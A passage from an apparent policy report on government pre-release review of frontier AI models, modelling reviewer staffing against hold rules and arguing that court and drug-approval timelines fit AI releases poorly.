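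If the reviewer sets aside ten staff-weeks a month for hard models, it can finish each one in three months, just as the next arrives. This leaves the routine models short by five staff-weeks a month, so the reviewer would have to either leave four of the year's 36 routine reviews undone or do about 11% less work on each. Either choice seems better than leaving the hard models half-tested, provided that the routine ones are much less dangerous.

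| Rule | Four hard models | 36 routine models | When the shortage shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Finished after 6, 9, 12 and 15 months | On time | Only if the reviewer reports open cases |
| 90-day tier with default release | Half the testing done on each | On time | When findings are incomplete |
| 90-day tier with default hold | Finished after 6, 9, 12 and 15 months | On time | After 3 months |
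| One 30-day extension, then release | A third of the testing done on each | On time | When findings are incomplete |
| 90-day hold, renewable on fresh findings | Two tested fully, two not at all | On time | When the first hold lapses, after 6 months |
| Staged release | With partners on day 30, public after 6 to 15 months | On time | When wider release stalls |
| Ten staff-weeks a month reserved | Finished after 3 months | Four a year not reviewed | When routine deadlines pass |
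| Ten reserved and five more hired | Finished after 3 months | On time | No shortage |

If reviewers have five more staff-weeks a month, a 90-day tier and reserved staff are enough to test the hard models fully, and the mean review time across all 40 reviews falls from 51 days to 36. An exemption would then only allow reviews to run late. Without the extra staff, reserving time for the hard models is still the best of these choices in a broad scheme, but it does little in a scheme that reviews only frontier models, because there are no routine reviews to take staff time from.

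These results depend on invented workloads, and hard models won't arrive exactly three months apart. If two arrived in the same month, the reserved staff would need six months to review both, so a reviewer needs some spare capacity even when its average workload matches what its staff can handle.

Nobody yet knows how much work these reviews take, either. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in AI policy generally, where acting early can entrench rules that don't work and waiting for evidence leaves people exposed to serious risks. A legislature that chose 90 days could reduce the risk of entrenching a bad limit by requiring the reviewer to record how much work each model took, and by revisiting the limit after a year.

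### Where courts and drug approval are poor guides

AI models lose their value quickly, whereas a drug that arrives eight months late can still sell for years and a criminal case doesn't become obsolete while the court prepares for trial. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 240-day review would last almost five times as long as the 2026 gap. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. For a developer working at that pace, a hold of unknown length may amount to a refusal, and the evaluators may spend months on a model that is no longer in demand.

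Competition between developers also weakens the case for a long hold. If the US government delays a model, a competitor outside the scheme may soon offer the same dangerous ability to anyone. Drug delays don't carry the same risk, because competing drugs for American patients also have to pass the FDA. Amodei writes that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a rival outside the scheme matches a held model after four months, an eight-month hold fully protects the public for only the first four, although defenders can use that time to repair their systems.

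Developers lose ground to competitors during such delays. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. A company might choose to accept that loss once, but developers in a voluntary scheme would have good reason to leave if a government imposed it repeatedly and with no end date.

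A developer can use a model to build the next one without releasing it to the public, and a rule against internal use would cause only a limited delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposed wait in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because developers continue their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. This is one model's forecast, but continued research with existing models would also limit what a long review could achieve.

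AI systems also differ from court cases and drugs because developers keep changing their models, and customers change them too. A court judges past events, and a company can't quietly change the formula of an approved drug. Mills explains that under the EU's rules, a business that substantially modifies someone else's system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use, takes on the original provider's duties. A long review before release would be weak evidence of what the model could do after several months of such changes. Sexton therefore wants evaluations to continue throughout development and after release.

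That requires lasting access to the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise but finds that the companies haven't fully kept it, partly to protect their intellectual property. Full access would also make a fixed limit easier to meet, because evaluators could start before the official review.

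Irreversible harm is the only difference that favours a longer review. A company can withdraw a dangerous drug to prevent further harm, and a court can correct some wrongful convictions on appeal. Published model weights can't be recalled, so a hold beyond the ordinary limit is easiest to defend before the weights are published. Even that hold needs a final date, because an unanswered application can harm the developer of an open model as much as any other applicant.
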